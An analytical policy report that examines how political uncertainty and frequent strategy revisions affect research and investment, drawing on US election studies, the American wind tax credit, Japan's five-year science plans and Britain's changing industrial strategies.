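Atanassov, Julio and Leng (2015), in *The Bright Side of Political Uncertainty*, found that American companies spend more on research when an election for governor approaches. They used 90,637 yearly observations of companies and 437 elections in 48 states between 1976 and 2013. Because states vote in different years, they could compare firms in states that were about to vote with firms in states that were not. R&D averaged 8.27 per cent of a firm's total assets in ordinary years and was 0.38 of a percentage point higher in election years, a relative increase of 4.6 per cent.

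The increase was about 7.3 per cent in the 99 elections decided by less than 5 points. It was 15 per cent in politically sensitive industries such as pharmaceuticals, defence and telecommunications, and 2.4 per cent elsewhere. R&D did not drop below its usual level the following year, which suggests that firms were not just bringing spending forward.

Governors seeking re-election might stimulate the local economy before a vote, which could raise R&D even if uncertainty had no effect. Atanassov and colleagues therefore looked at 120 elections in which term limits prevented the governor from running again. R&D rose even more in these cases. The published version of the paper (Atanassov, Julio and Leng, 2024) relied on close elections and again found an increase.

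Capital investment moves in the opposite direction to R&D. Jens found that it falls by 5 per cent before governors' elections, and by up to 15 per cent among the firms most exposed to politics. This fall could explain very little of the increase in R&D as a share of assets. Building less would raise that share by reducing assets, but buildings and equipment make up less than a quarter of the average firm's assets in the R&D study, and the 5 per cent dip applies to only one year's investment.

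### How both results can hold

One explanation is that research gives a firm the option to make a larger investment later. Suppose a company can spend $5 million on research this year, which would let it build a $100 million plant next year. If policy is settled and the plant will be worth $102 million, building it gains the company $2 million, which is less than the research costs. Now suppose an election makes it equally likely that the plant will be worth $122 million or $82 million. The average is still $102 million, but the company will build only if the plant is worth $122 million. Its expected gain is half of $22 million, or $11 million, which is more than the research costs.

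Atanassov gave a similar example in Irwin-Gish (2025), *Research finds political uncertainty leads to growth, innovation*. A company is considering spending $9 million on initial research into solar panels. If policy is stable, the opportunity is worth $7.26 million according to the Black-Scholes formula, a standard method of pricing financial options. If an election might change environmental policy, it is worth $11.23 million and the company should go ahead.

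This reasoning applies only if the new policy could turn out much better for the firm as well as much worse, and if the firm will learn which before it has to spend the larger sum. It does not apply to a government review that can only cut support. Even when it applies, the firm starts the research but delays building the plant, which is consistent with the fall in capital investment that Jens found.

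Geography may explain more of the difference. Nathan Falk and Cameron Shelton found that close governors' races can permanently drive manufacturers' investment out of a state, and that some of it moves to neighbouring states, according to the American Economic Association's *Politically risky business* (2019). Andrew Yizhou Liu found that US public companies between 2010 and 2019 sought more highly skilled staff when governors' elections were close, often in nearby states without close elections, according to the Sam M. Walton College of Business's *Why Do Companies Hire More Skilled Workers During Political Uncertainty?* A company's total R&D can therefore rise even as it does less in the state with the uncertain election. Bhattacharya and colleagues assigned patents to the inventor's country, so their figures would include such a loss if the work moved abroad.

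The effect also depends on a firm's position in its industry. Keum (2020), in *Policy Uncertainty, Technological Competition, and Industry Dynamism*, studied 72,338 yearly observations of US public companies from 1985 to 2006. In the theories of R&D races that Keum started from, if the firm that spends most is certain to win, a leader can match its rivals' spending and the others give up. If luck also matters, a firm that is behind still has a chance and keeps investing. Keum argued that uncertain policy makes luck matter more, which helps the firms that are behind.

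Keum measured uncertainty by counting newspaper articles that mention the economy, policy and uncertainty together, and defined laggards as firms with a return on assets below their industry's median. When uncertainty rose by one standard deviation, leaders' patents three years later were 2.4 per cent lower. Laggards did about 1.7 per cent better, which implies that their patents fell by only about 0.7 per cent. Uncertainty therefore narrowed the gap between leaders and laggards while reducing innovation overall. Keum found no such advantage for laggards in capital investment.

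The newspaper index is the same for every firm in a given year, so the study has only 22 yearly levels of uncertainty, and these tend to be higher when the risk of recession is high. Keum's comparison of leaders and laggards in the same industry and year largely avoids this problem, but the estimate of the overall fall does not. Keum also found that uncertainty about taxes had little or no effect on patents, while uncertainty about regulation and government spending had larger effects. This seems to conflict with the studies of tax breaks, although most newspaper articles about tax are probably not about R&D credits.

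The studies still disagree in part. Bhattacharya and colleagues found that listed companies' R&D fell after national elections, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that uncertainty makes research more valuable. The most likely explanation is that a national election can affect the national market, patent law and federal research funding all at once, while a governor's election puts some policies in doubt but leaves these unchanged. A new technology strategy probably has an effect somewhere between the two, because it leaves most taxes and trade rules alone but applies to the whole country, so firms can't avoid it by hiring in another state.

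### A tax credit that kept expiring

American wind power shows how strongly firms can respond when a government repeatedly interrupts a single policy. In 1992 Congress created the production tax credit, which rewards owners of new wind farms for each unit of electricity they sell during the first ten years. The credit had an expiry date, and Congress repeatedly renewed it late or at the last moment. The installation figures below are rounded and come from the American Wind Energy Association, then the industry's trade body.

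| Year | Status of the credit | New wind capacity (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | In force, due to expire in December | 1,700 |
| 2002 | Lapsed, renewed in March | 400 |
| 2003 | In force, due to expire in December | 1,700 |
| 2004 | Lapsed, renewed in October | 400 |
| 2005 | In force, renewed in August before it expired | 2,400 |
| 2012 | In force, due to expire in December | 13,100 |
| 2013 | Renewed on 2 January | 1,100 |

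Installations fell by about three-quarters in both 2002 and 2004. Reverse causation is less of a concern here than in the studies of tax breaks, because Congress set the expiry dates in advance and renewals usually had to wait for larger bills on taxes or energy.

The slumps exaggerate the damage, because developers rushed to finish wind farms before each deadline. Those who did so kept the credit for its full ten years. Theory predicts this rush when existing plants keep a subsidy but new ones might not get it. The effect is clearest in 2013, when installations fell by more than 90 per cent even though the credit was in force for almost the whole year. Developers had finished as many projects as they could in 2012 and had few left to complete. Between 2001 and 2005 they installed 6,600 megawatts, or about 1,300 a year, but the table does not show how much they would have built with a steady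 credit.

Barradale (2010), in *Impact of public policy uncertainty on renewable energy investment*, attributed the slumps mainly to negotiations between wind developers and electricity companies. The two sides sign long-term contracts for power, and they struggled to agree on a price without knowing whether Congress would renew the credit. Many people took the slumps as proof that wind power could not survive without the credit, but on Barradale's account, ending it permanently might have caused a smaller slump than leaving it in doubt, because both sides could have set a price knowing there would be no credit.

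Federal support for wind power continued throughout this period, and the trouble came from a default that ended support if Congress failed to act in time. A review clause that keeps existing terms in place until the government changes them should cause much less disruption than one that ends support on a fixed date. With such a clause, governments that want to revise their strategies often can schedule frequent reviews without putting every grant or tax credit at risk each time.

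### Unstable instruments and revised documents

These studies cover policy instruments, elections or uncertainty in general, and none counts how often governments rewrite their strategies. Westmore ranked countries by how often they reversed R&D tax policy between 1982 and 2008. Britain had the fewest reversals, while Japan was near the top, just behind Australia and Belgium. Yet Japan has published its science plans on a regular timetable since 1996, while Britain is known for rewriting its industrial strategy. The comparison is rough, because much of the British rewriting came after 2008, but it suggests that a country can have regular plans and unstable tax breaks, or the reverse.

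Elections are also an imperfect proxy for strategy revisions. A new government may keep its predecessor's strategy, and a government may replace its own between elections. Even when a new strategy follows an election, many other policies change at the same time.

The studies also don't estimate how much a country gains when a government corrects an outdated strategy, only how much research it loses when policy is unstable or uncertain. They therefore provide some evidence for one term in the simple formula for the review interval, the harm done by a revision, but none on how quickly a strategy goes out of date. Even the evidence on harm is indirect, because a revision that left every grant and tax credit unchanged would not appear in Westmore's count of reversals and might cause firms little concern.

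A direct test would need the date of each national strategy, a judgement about whether each new version updated or replaced the last, and a record of which policy instruments changed with it. Researchers could then compare revisions that changed the instruments with those that changed only the text. Without such data, the statistics give governments good reason not to switch tax credits on and off, but little guidance on how often to revise their strategies.

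## Japan's five-year science and technology plans, 1996 to 2030

The statistical studies lack a case like Japan, whose government has kept the same five-year interval between strategies for thirty years, under many prime ministers and through several recessions. This regularity was not enough for Japanese science to do well. Japan fell from fourth in the world to thirteenth by number of highly cited papers, and successive governments have acknowledged the decline in the plans themselves.

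### A timetable the law does not set

The plans rest on a Basic Law that the Diet, Japan's parliament, passed unanimously in 1995. According to the education ministry's 2015 history of the plans, members of the Diet introduced the bill themselves. By then Japan had caught up with Europe and the United States in much of industry, and it needed a policy for opening new fields of science instead of following other countries.

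The Government of Japan's *Basic Act on Science, Technology, and Innovation* (1995), as the law is now called, requires the government to write a plan, consult a council about it beforehand and publish it. The government must also review the plan "as appropriate", in light of scientific progress and the effects of its own policies, and revise it if necessary. Its duty to fund the plan is weaker, as it must only "endeavor" to find the money in each year's budget, as far as the national finances permit.

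The Act does not mention five years, and its review clause sets no date or triggering event, so the five-year cycle is a habit. Japan has kept to it, unlike the American agencies that apparently let promised reviews lapse. One likely reason is that every plan contains a spending target, which gives ministries, universities and companies an interest in the next one.

The Council for Science, Technology and Innovation, which the prime minister chairs, leads the drafting of the plans. It dates from 2001 and took its present name in 2014. The Cabinet Office's *第84回総合科学技術・イノベーション会議議事概要* (2026), the minutes of its March 2026 meeting, lists the finance, education and industry ministers as members, alongside the president of Keio University, a University of Tokyo chemist and advisers to a bank and a textile company. The council met for six minutes on the morning the Cabinet adopted the seventh plan,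 so the bargaining was clearly over by then. Expert panels had reported the previous November, and the Japan Science and Technology Agency's *Strong push for a new basic plan* (2026) describes a schedule of a draft in January, then public comment, and a Cabinet decision by the end of March.

Since 2018 the government has also published an Integrated Innovation Strategy every year. The Cabinet Office's *統合イノベーション戦略2026（概要）（案）* (2026), the outline of the latest one, defines it as a yearly strategy, under the five-year plan, that selects priorities based on changed circumstances and progress so far. As designed, this is close to the layered approach that theory favours, in which goals are set at long intervals and priorities at short ones.

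The yearly strategy may be less of a review than its definition implies. The 2026 edition mostly gathers the ministries' main measures under the plan's six headings. Ministers approved it on 14 July by circulating the papers instead of meeting, according to the Cabinet Office's *第24回統合イノベーション戦略推進会議 議事要旨* (2026).

### Seven plans and their money

The table combines MEXT's summary of the plans with the Cabinet Office's figure for the sixth plan. "Provided" means money the government put in its budgets.

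| Plan | Fiscal years | Main theme | Target (trillion yen) | Provided (trillion yen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1996–2000 | More research funding; 10,000 postdoctoral researchers | 17 | 17.6 |
| 2nd | 2001–2005 | Four priority fields: life sciences, IT, environment, nanotechnology | 24 | 21.1 |
| 3rd | 2006–2010 | The same four fields, plus four lesser ones such as energy | 25 | 21.7 |
| 4th | 2011–2015 | Earthquake recovery, green innovation, health | 25 | 22.9 |
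| 5th | 2016–2020 | Society 5.0 | 26 | 25.9 |
| 6th | 2021–2025 | Society 5.0, research universities, start-ups | 30 | 43.6 |
| 7th | 2026–2030 | "Revival of science", 17 priority technology areas, national security | 60 (45 on the old definition) | – |

Governments promised 100 trillion yen across the second to fifth plans and provided 91.6 trillion. Spending fell short under all four, although the fifth came within 0.1 trillion yen of its target. When the Diet amended the Basic Law in 2020, legislators noted in a resolution attached to the bill that the government had missed its targets since the second plan, and urged it to increase the science budget.

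The third plan shows how a fixed target can go wrong. Its target of 25 trillion yen was based on assumed nominal economic growth of 3.1 per cent a year, according to slides on the council's 2010 proposals. When the financial crisis hit in 2008, the plan's third year, the economy shrank. The government kept the target and fell 3.3 trillion yen short, the largest gap of any plan.

The sixth plan's total of 43.6 trillion yen was 45 per cent above target. Part of that money went into multi-year funds that will pay out during the seventh plan, so laboratories had not received the full amount by 2025.

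The Cabinet Office's list of indicators sets the seventh plan's target of 60 trillion yen beside the 43.6 trillion of the previous five years, but most of that 38 per cent increase comes from a broader definition. The new figure also counts tax relief for companies' research, government loans and investments, and returns on a university endowment. On the old definition the target is 45 trillion yen, a rise of about 3 per cent. If prices rise by more than that, the government could hit its target while buying less research than before.

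### Results against the goals

Government spending was meant to draw in private spending. The fourth and fifth plans set a goal of raising Japan's total spending on research and development (R&D), public and private, to 4 per cent of GDP. It reached 3.5 per cent under both plans, and about 3.7 per cent in 2023.

By then the government had replaced the ratio with a target in yen. The sixth plan called for total spending of 120 trillion yen, but after four of its five years spending had reached 86.3 trillion. Reaching the target would have required 33.7 trillion in the final year, compared with an average of 21.6 trillion in the first four. The seventh plan's goal of 180 trillion averages 36 trillion a year, two-thirds above that four-year average.

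The National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), a research institute under the education ministry, publishes the best-known measure of scientific output. It counts the papers among the world's most cited 10 per cent and splits the credit for joint papers between countries. *Despite High Spending, Japan Trails Global Leaders in Top-Cited Science Papers* summarises NISTEP's 2026 report, in which Japan had 3,163 such papers a year from 2022 to 2024. China had 84,392, the United States 29,911 and Britain, in third place, 7,696.

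Japan published 66,214 papers a year, the fifth-highest total of any country, and 4.8 per cent of them were among the most-cited tenth worldwide. The world average is 10 per cent.

Japan has ranked thirteenth for several years, but its count has kept falling. The count was 3,719 two editions earlier, according to the news site 客观日本 (2024), and has since fallen by about 15 per cent. The government aims to reach third place by 2035, five years after the seventh plan ends. Based on today's figures, that would require 2.4 times Japan's current count.

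Other measures have moved little. The figures are the government's own.

| Measure | Earlier | Latest | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of academics' working time spent on research | 32.9% (2017) | 32.2% (2022) | 50% (2030) |
| Doctorates awarded in a year | 15,564 (2020) | 15,744 (2024) | 20,000 (2030) |
| Science and engineering doctorate holders hired by industry in a year | 1,176 (2020) | 1,363 (2022) | 2,150 (2025) |

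The research-time goal may be easier to meet than it looks, because the 32.2 per cent figure is an average for academics across Japanese universities, while the 50 per cent target applies only to a group of leading research universities. If academics there already spend more of their time on research, part of the promised improvement will come from measuring a different group. Meanwhile, the share of time that academics spend on administration and similar duties rose from 18 to 19.7 per cent.

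The number of students starting a doctorate peaked in 2003 and then declined for most of two decades. It rose by 4.4 per cent in 2023 and reached 16,212 in 2025. In NISTEP's 2023 survey, most front-line researchers called the supply of able doctoral students severely insufficient.

The plans did better on goals closer to the market. By the 2024 fiscal year Japan had a record 5,074 companies that had grown out of universities, and it had passed the sixth plan's target for large start-ups. Japan also leads the world in patent families, meaning inventions protected in two or more countries, and its performance looks much stronger when judged by patents than by papers.

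### Why research declined

The simplest explanation for Japan's drop in the rankings is that its universities had too little money. The government's science budgets grew about two and a half times between the first plan and the sixth, but spending on research in universities, which produce a large part of the country's papers, has been roughly flat since 2000. Other major countries raised theirs a great deal. If they had increased spending by 3 per cent a year for twenty years, they would now be spending 80 per cent more, and Japan would have dropped down the rankings even if its scientists worked as well as ever.

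The Communist Party's newspaper *Akahata* and the conservative Cabinet agree on this point. *Akahata* blames flat university funding in an editorial translated in Japan Press Weekly's *Gov't science and technology plan may involve further utilization of universities* (2026), and the Cabinet gives the same reason in the seventh plan.

Critics also object to how the government distributed the money, which they call "selection and concentration". In 2004 the government turned the national universities into separate corporations, each with an operating grant that pays for permanent staff and running costs. Over the following years it reduced these grants and expanded competitive research funding. Researchers then spent more time on applications and reports, and universities unsure of next year's income hired young scientists on short contracts.

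When the fifth plan began, The Japan Times (2016) blamed the decline on past policy mistakes. In the sixth plan, the government itself reported more fixed-term posts for young researchers and less time for research. In the seventh, the Cabinet goes further. It calls it indispensable to give researchers funding without selection, and promises a large increase in operating grants.

Selection can't be the whole cause. According to an IFENG lecture series (2024), Britain graded university departments on a seven-point scale and gave no research money to those in the bottom two grades. Even with such strict selection, Britain ranks third in the world for highly cited papers. The damage in Japan may have come from selecting while total funding stood still, or from selecting projects that last a few years instead of departments that can plan ahead.

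Under the first plan, the government set out to support 10,000 postdoctoral researchers but did not create permanent jobs for them on the same scale. Seeing older colleagues move from one short contract to the next, with poor prospects, probably also discouraged students from starting doctorates.

The science journalist 小岩井 (2026) reports that many doctoral students in Japan also pay tuition, unlike those in France, Germany and the Netherlands. The Engineering Academy of Japan issued urgent appeals for better support in 2017, 2019 and 2021. Enrolment began to recover after the government expanded allowances for doctoral students, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

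Demography is a weaker explanation. Japan has fewer young people than it used to, but the government reports that the number of researchers has held steady. Japan still has 703,000 researchers, the third most in the world. South Korea has a lower birth rate than Japan, yet has overtaken it in highly cited papers.

Company strategy matters mainly through its effect on universities. In 2023 Japanese companies spent 16.1 trillion yen on R&D and paid universities 103 billion yen for joint research, equal to about 0.6 per cent of their R&D spending. MEXT (2026) finds that this cooperation is growing steadily but is still far behind that of leading British and American universities, which also recover more of their overheads from companies. Japanese companies also hire few people with doctorates, which makes a doctorate less attractive.

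China's rise explains some, but not most, of Japan's fall. By definition only one paper in ten can be in the top tenth, so when China's share grows, other countries' combined share shrinks. JST's *Research paper status of major countries* (2025) reports that highly cited papers fell in many countries, with China the main exception.

Murakami (2025), a researcher at NISTEP, argues that because scientists tend to cite work from their own country, the growing weight of China and developing countries in citations has changed what a highly cited paper means. But China accounts for only one of the nine places Japan dropped, and France and South Korea overtook Japan despite facing the same Chinese competition.

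Timing is a more awkward problem for all these explanations. IFENG found that the share of Japan's papers reaching the top tenth had been stagnant for forty years, since well before the first plan. On this view, Japanese research was already weak by world standards before the plans and the 2004 reform, and Japan lost its rank because of that weakness once other countries spent more and improved.

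Flat university resources explain Japan's fall in rank better than the other explanations do. They are specific to Japan, their timing matches the fall, and they account for lost research time as well as lost papers. This is still a judgement, because many other things changed in Japanese universities in the same years.

### A regular plan on top of irregular money

Japan's stable plans partly hid unstable funding. Total spending fell short of its target four times in a row and then exceeded it by 45 per cent, partly because of one-off payments into funds. Universities' core funding had the opposite problem, staying too steady while costs rose and competitors advanced. A reader of the plans would have seen a rising headline target and missed both problems.

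Policy instruments changed more often than the plans did. The government launched a cross-ministry research programme in 2014, during the fourth plan, and the Moonshot programme for very ambitious research in 2018, during the fifth. It added a 10 trillion yen university endowment in 2021, and then two schemes for selected research universities.

Each scheme may have been sensible, but a university has to learn the rules of every new one and bid for it. In the seventh plan, the government promises to review existing schemes so that a growing number of them doesn't add to researchers' paperwork. The reversals of R&D tax policy that Westmore counted fit the same pattern.

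The seventh plan includes some remedies. The government intends to move all of its main competitive research grants into multi-year funds and to adjust the universities' core grants for inflation from 2028. Sanae Takaichi, the prime minister, told the council to consider a "substantial expansion" of core funding, and JST notes that no earlier prime minister had put it so strongly.

The same agency's report on the plan's approval, *The Cabinet Approved 7th Science, Technology and Innovation Basic Plan* (2026), ends with doubts about whether the money will last, since "quiet but important investments tend to get forgotten" when austerity returns. The law does not prevent the next government from keeping the plan and cutting the grants.

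### How the cycle coped with shocks

The most serious disruption came at the start of the fourth plan, which was due to begin on 1 April 2011. The council had delivered its proposals on 24 December 2010, but on 11 March an earthquake and tsunami struck north-eastern Japan and caused the Fukushima nuclear accident. The government reopened the text, made recovery from the disaster one of its main themes and adopted the plan in August. The third plan had expired in March, so Japan had no plan in force for more than four months.

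The revision was quick partly because the Cabinet had not yet adopted the plan, so nobody had invested on the basis of it and changing it broke no promises. The revision cost in the simple formula for the review interval was therefore unusually low. If the earthquake had come two years later, ministers would have had to amend a plan already in force or work around it.

Other shocks suggest that they would have worked around it. The financial crisis came in the middle of the third plan, but the plan's spending target stayed the same. Covid-19 arrived in the last year of the fifth plan, and the government responded with digital reforms outside that plan. In the sixth plan, the government admitted that digitalisation under the fifth had mostly made existing work more efficient and had created few new kinds of business.

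ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, twenty months after the sixth plan and more than three years before the seventh. In the meantime, the government responded to generative AI through its yearly strategies and a separate AI plan. The seventh plan, in March 2026, gave a whole section to AI in scientific research. Japan was therefore able to react between five-year plans, although its main strategy was the last document to change.

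The themes changed with almost every plan, not always in the same direction. The second and third plans concentrated money on chosen fields of science. In the fourth plan, the government turned to problems society needed to solve, then in the fifth it brought back a list of key technologies, such as AI and robotics. The seventh names 17 priority areas, from shipbuilding to fusion energy. By Howlett and Cashore's test, these back-and-forth changes look more like churn than progress.

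Some of these changes are smaller than they look, since biotechnology, information technology and advanced materials appear in most of the lists. Society 5.0 carried over from the fifth plan to the sixth, but in the seventh the government says only that it has kept the idea in mind.

In the seventh plan, the government also tries to be both stable and flexible. Six of the 17 areas, including AI, quantum technology and semiconductors, are "national strategic" areas, which the government promises to support for the full five years so that companies and universities can plan. It may revise the wider list whenever circumstances change.

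But the government reserves the right to review the six if conditions shift sharply, and it does not define a sharp shift. According to Cabinet Office minutes of July 2026, a deputy minister told the council that all 17 areas match those of the government's growth strategy, and spoke of later additions as markets and technology develop. Science priorities may therefore come to follow the timetable of economic policy.

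### What one country can show

Japan has always renewed its plan every five years, so its record can't show whether frequent revision works better than rare revision. Its early years aren't a clean baseline either, because the second plan, a reorganisation of ministries and the new council all arrived in 2001, and the university reform followed in 2004. Attributing the fall in rank to any one of these changes would require ruling out the others.

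Officials also have to write each plan before they know much about the results of the last, even when they see interim findings. The Mitsubishi Research Institute (三菱総合研究所, 2026) completed its final report on the sixth plan's progress for the Cabinet Office in the same month that the Cabinet adopted the seventh. Scientific results can take much longer to assess. Two Japanese scientists won Nobel prizes in 2025 for work on immune cells and porous materials that they had begun in the 1990s. If prizes are the measure, the fifth plan's results may not be known until the 2040s.

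Japan's record disproves the idea that publishing a strategy regularly is enough to produce strong research, and the idea that a fixed timetable prevents a government from responding to a disaster. It can't show whether Japan would have done worse without the plans. If ministries had not had a target to cite every year, research budgets might have been even smaller and the decline steeper.

The seventh plan may allow a slightly better comparison. Six areas are now promised five years' support, while the other eleven can change at any time, under the same government and in the same economy. If companies invest more in the six, stability may be part of the reason. But the government chose those six because they already looked promising, and it is also giving them better tax breaks, so researchers would have to separate the effect of the promised support from these other advantages.

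## Britain's repeated rewriting of its industrial strategy

Japan has kept the same planning interval since 1996, regardless of who was in office. Since the 2008 financial crisis, British governments have adopted an industrial strategy, dropped it, governed without one and then written another, usually soon after a new minister or prime minister arrived. Some schemes survived these changes and others didn't, which also allows a rough comparison within Britain.

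### The sequence since 2008

The table draws mainly on *Industrial strategy in the UK* (Mahmood, Hutton and Pickett, 2025), a House of Commons Library briefing, and *Making markets in practice* (Alvis, Dibb and colleagues, 2023), a report from the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a centre-left think tank.

| Published | Strategy | Minister | Horizon | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
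| 2009 | "Industrial activism" | Peter Mandelson | Open-ended | Labour lost power in May 2010 |
| March 2011 | The Plan for Growth | George Osborne | Open-ended | Cable's strategy took over in 2012 |
| September 2012 | Industrial Strategy | Vince Cable | Open-ended | Sajid Javid dropped it after the 2015 election |
| July 2015 | Productivity Plan | Sajid Javid | Open-ended | Theresa May became prime minister in July 2016 |
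| November 2017 | Industrial Strategy | Greg Clark | Missions due between 2030 and 2040 | Kwasi Kwarteng scrapped it in March 2021 |
| March 2021 | Plan for Growth | Rishi Sunak | Open-ended | Truss brought in her own plan |
| September 2022 | Growth Plan | Liz Truss | Open-ended | Jeremy Hunt reversed most of it within weeks |
| March 2023 | Growth Plan | Jeremy Hunt | Open-ended | Labour won the July 2024 election |
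| June 2025 | Modern Industrial Strategy | Jonathan Reynolds | 10 years | Still in force in December 2026 |

After the crash, Mandelson wanted the state to back growth industries in services as well as manufacturing. The coalition government formed in 2010 was at first reluctant to intervene, partly from conviction and partly because it was cutting public spending. It changed its mind after developments in the aerospace and rail industries. Cable, as business secretary, chose 11 sectors and gave each a forum where company leaders met senior ministers. The government also set up the Catapult centres, which help firms turn research into products.

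Javid, Cable's Conservative successor, disliked the phrase "industrial strategy" and spoke of an "industrial approach". When steel plants closed in 2015 and 2016, the government looked for buyers and paid for retraining, but gave no direct support to keep the plants open.

May reversed course again and created a business ministry with "industrial strategy" in its name. Clark's white paper of November 2017 was 254 pages long, according to a lecture published by The Strand Group at King's College London. It combined economy-wide measures on skills and infrastructure, "sector deals" with ten industries, and missions such as halving the energy use of new buildings by 2030. In November 2018 the government set up an Industrial Strategy Council led by Andy Haldane, then the Bank of England's chief economist, to measure progress.

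In March 2021 Kwarteng, the new business secretary, told the Commons that the strategy was "a pudding without a theme". The Treasury's Plan for Growth replaced it nine years before the earliest mission deadline, and the government closed the council without a successor.

Sunak's government had no overall industrial strategy. Kemi Badenoch, the business secretary, told MPs that one would only be a "brochure" that went out of date as soon as it was printed. The government still published separate plans for semiconductors, batteries, critical minerals and advanced manufacturing. Clark complained that an "undercover strategy is self-defeating", since firms need to know what it is.

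Labour's strategy of June 2025 covers eight sectors and 37 "frontier industries" within them. In *Delivering the new industrial strategy will be a huge test for government*, Giles Wilkes, a former Downing Street adviser now at the Institute for Government think tank, calculates that meeting the strategy's sector targets would nearly double investment over ten years. An advisory council, whose members include Clark, tracks six measures such as business investment and exports.

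### What Burnham has done with it

Burnham kept the strategy. On 20 July 2026 he brought Reynolds back as business secretary, added science to the job and abolished the separate science and technology department (Jones, 2026, *Reynolds returns to a beefed-up business brief as Burnham axes DSIT*). Writing that month in *The industrial strategy*, Wilkes called this a commitment most incoming prime ministers had failed to show.

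Burnham has since set a new aim alongside the old document, to "reindustrialise" Britain. *Can Andy Burnham 'reindustrialise' Britain?* (Misra, 2026) describes the plan as reviving towns like Blyth with a mix of traditional industry, clean energy and technology. In September the chancellor, John Healey, announced investment in manufacturing and apprenticeships (Holder, *'Only long term answer'*, 2026). In a November debate, the Labour MP Andy MacNae said that about 100 MPs had joined a group to turn the idea into policy (Hansard, *Reindustrialisation*, 2026).

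The Industrial Strategy Advisory Council's *Annual Report 2026* found that the strategy's priorities "remain the right ones" and presented the strategy as the national framework for reindustrialisation. The fit is imperfect because, as Wilkes points out, Burnham has not said what reindustrialisation means, and many of the chosen industries are services. Whether the strategy is refreshed or replaced will probably depend on the ten-year plan that Burnham has promised.

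### Eleven strategies, or seven, or three

IPPR's count of 11 strategies in 13 years is the best-known measure of how often Britain changes its industrial strategy. Alvis and colleagues listed the economic, industrial and technology strategies from 2010 to 2023 that they considered major, and acknowledged that the selection was their own judgement. Nine business secretaries and seven chancellors served in the same period.

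Seven of the 11 are in the table above. The other four are Michael Heseltine's *No Stone Unturned* (October 2012), David Willetts's list of eight technologies (January 2013), Boris Johnson's ten-point green plan (November 2020) and the Levelling Up white paper (February 2022). Most of these added to the existing strategy. For example, the coalition supported the eight technologies alongside Cable's sectors, and the Treasury called levelling up the "most important mission" of its own Plan for Growth.

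On IPPR's list, a new document appeared every 14 months on average, which fits the claim in the Tony Blair Institute's *Making UK Industrial Strategy Work* that the average strategy since 2010 has lasted barely more than a year. If only the seven are counted, the average gap is two years. The Institute for Government applied an even stricter test and counted three industrial strategies in the decade to 2017.

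The pace was also uneven. Five of IPPR's 11 documents came out in the 28 months from November 2020 to March 2023, under three prime ministers, compared with only two in the almost eight years before that. A firm planning a factory in 2014 faced much more stable policy than one planning in 2022, a difference the average does not show.

### What the rewriting cost

Reorganisation is the only direct cost for which there is an estimate. The Institute for Government estimates that a new department costs at least £15 million in its first year. The business ministry changed its name and responsibilities in 2016, 2023 and 2026, which at that rate cost at least £45 million in total. The institute expects larger losses from disruption, officials leaving and businesses no longer engaging with schemes they expect to vanish, but it has not estimated them.

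In a press release, IPPR (2023) made the much bigger claim that constant changes of policy and people had led to a decade of low investment and low growth. The think tank has an interest in the subject, since IPPR (2025) said it had "heavily influenced" Labour's strategy and had lent staff to key departments.

The best-known estimate of Britain's missing investment comes from IPPR's *Now is the time to confront UK’s investment-phobia*. It calculates how much more Britain would have invested between 2006 and 2021 if its investment, as a share of GDP, had matched the median G7 country's. The shortfall was £354.3 billion for business and £208.4 billion for government, a total of £562.7 billion in 2019 prices. A later IPPR estimate was £1.9 trillion, according to Daily Maverick's *UK investment rate ‘worst in G7’ with £1.9-trillion gap* (2024), but it covered three decades instead of 16 years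 and compared Britain with the G7 average instead of the median.

Neither calculation measures churn. Both show how far Britain lags behind other countries for all reasons combined, including the financial crisis, Brexit, energy prices and the mix of industries. Some of the gap clearly has causes other than churn. More than a third of the £562.7 billion is a shortfall in the government's own spending, which ministers could have raised under any strategy. Business investment was last at the G7 median in 2005, six years before the first strategy on IPPR's list. If the business gap had built up evenly, about £111 billion of it would have come before 2011.

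A rough calculation suggests that policy churn might explain about a third of the gap in business investment between Britain and France, and less than a tenth of the gap with Japan. British firms invest 11.1 per cent of GDP, against 12.7 per cent in France and 18.2 per cent in Japan, according to IPPR's *Revealed* (2026). If doubt about policy lowers British business investment by 5 per cent every year, the same fall that Jens found before elections for American governors, firms would invest 11.7 per cent of GDP without it. Nobody has measured the British effect, so the true share could be larger or smaller, but churn would have to lower investment by more than 5 per cent to account for most of either gap.

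IPPR's *Rock bottom* (2024) shows that Britain and France had the same level of business investment in 2005, which makes France the most interesting comparison for this argument. Repeated changes to industrial strategy could explain what went wrong in Britain after that, but so could anything else that happened to Britain and not to France.

### What businesses say

Manufacturers have long complained about inconsistent policy. In a 2023 survey by their trade body, Make UK, eight in ten said the lack of an industrial strategy put them at a disadvantage against foreign competitors. Smart Manufacturing Week (2023) reported that only a quarter called this lack the main reason for the sector's slow growth. Later that year, three-quarters complained of inconsistent policy, according to BDO's *Manufacturing battens down the hatches as downturn looms*.

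In the following survey, 57 per cent of respondents said they would invest more in response to a long-term strategy (*Industrial strategy is game changer*, Controls, Drives & Automation). The sample was 161 senior executives (*Industrial Strategy fosters confidence for UK manufacturing*, The Engineer), so the margin of error is about 8 points either way.

In Make UK's *Industrial Strategy*, 55 per cent of manufacturers reported no benefit a year after the strategy they had asked for arrived, and 3 per cent reported significant benefits. This is partly because the main cut in electricity costs will not start until 2027. The cut will also reach only about 10,000 of Britain's 130,000 manufacturing firms. Make UK still wants the government to keep the strategy and deliver it faster.

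These surveys are good evidence that manufacturers dislike frequent changes in strategy, but weak evidence of how much investment those changes prevent. They record opinions and intentions, executives have no reason to deny that a long-term plan would help, and the body that runs the surveys campaigns for an industrial strategy.

### What changed and what stayed

For *UK's Industrial Policy*, Coyle and Muhtar (2021) read the main British policy documents since the 1960s and mapped the ministries, agencies and councils that carried them out. They concluded that policy follows the political cycle, even when power passes between two leaders of the same party. They also found that presentation changed more than substance. When the Plan for Growth replaced the 2017 strategy, many specific measures continued with new targets, and ministers promised to honour the existing sector deals. The deal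 on artificial intelligence became the starting point for a national AI strategy.

The main losses in 2021 were in institutions and goals. The government dropped independent oversight, left the future of the local industrial strategies unclear and omitted the missions. Coyle and Muhtar found that the government consulted nobody about the switch, whereas it heard from more than 400 organisations and individuals for the Innovation Strategy it published four months later.

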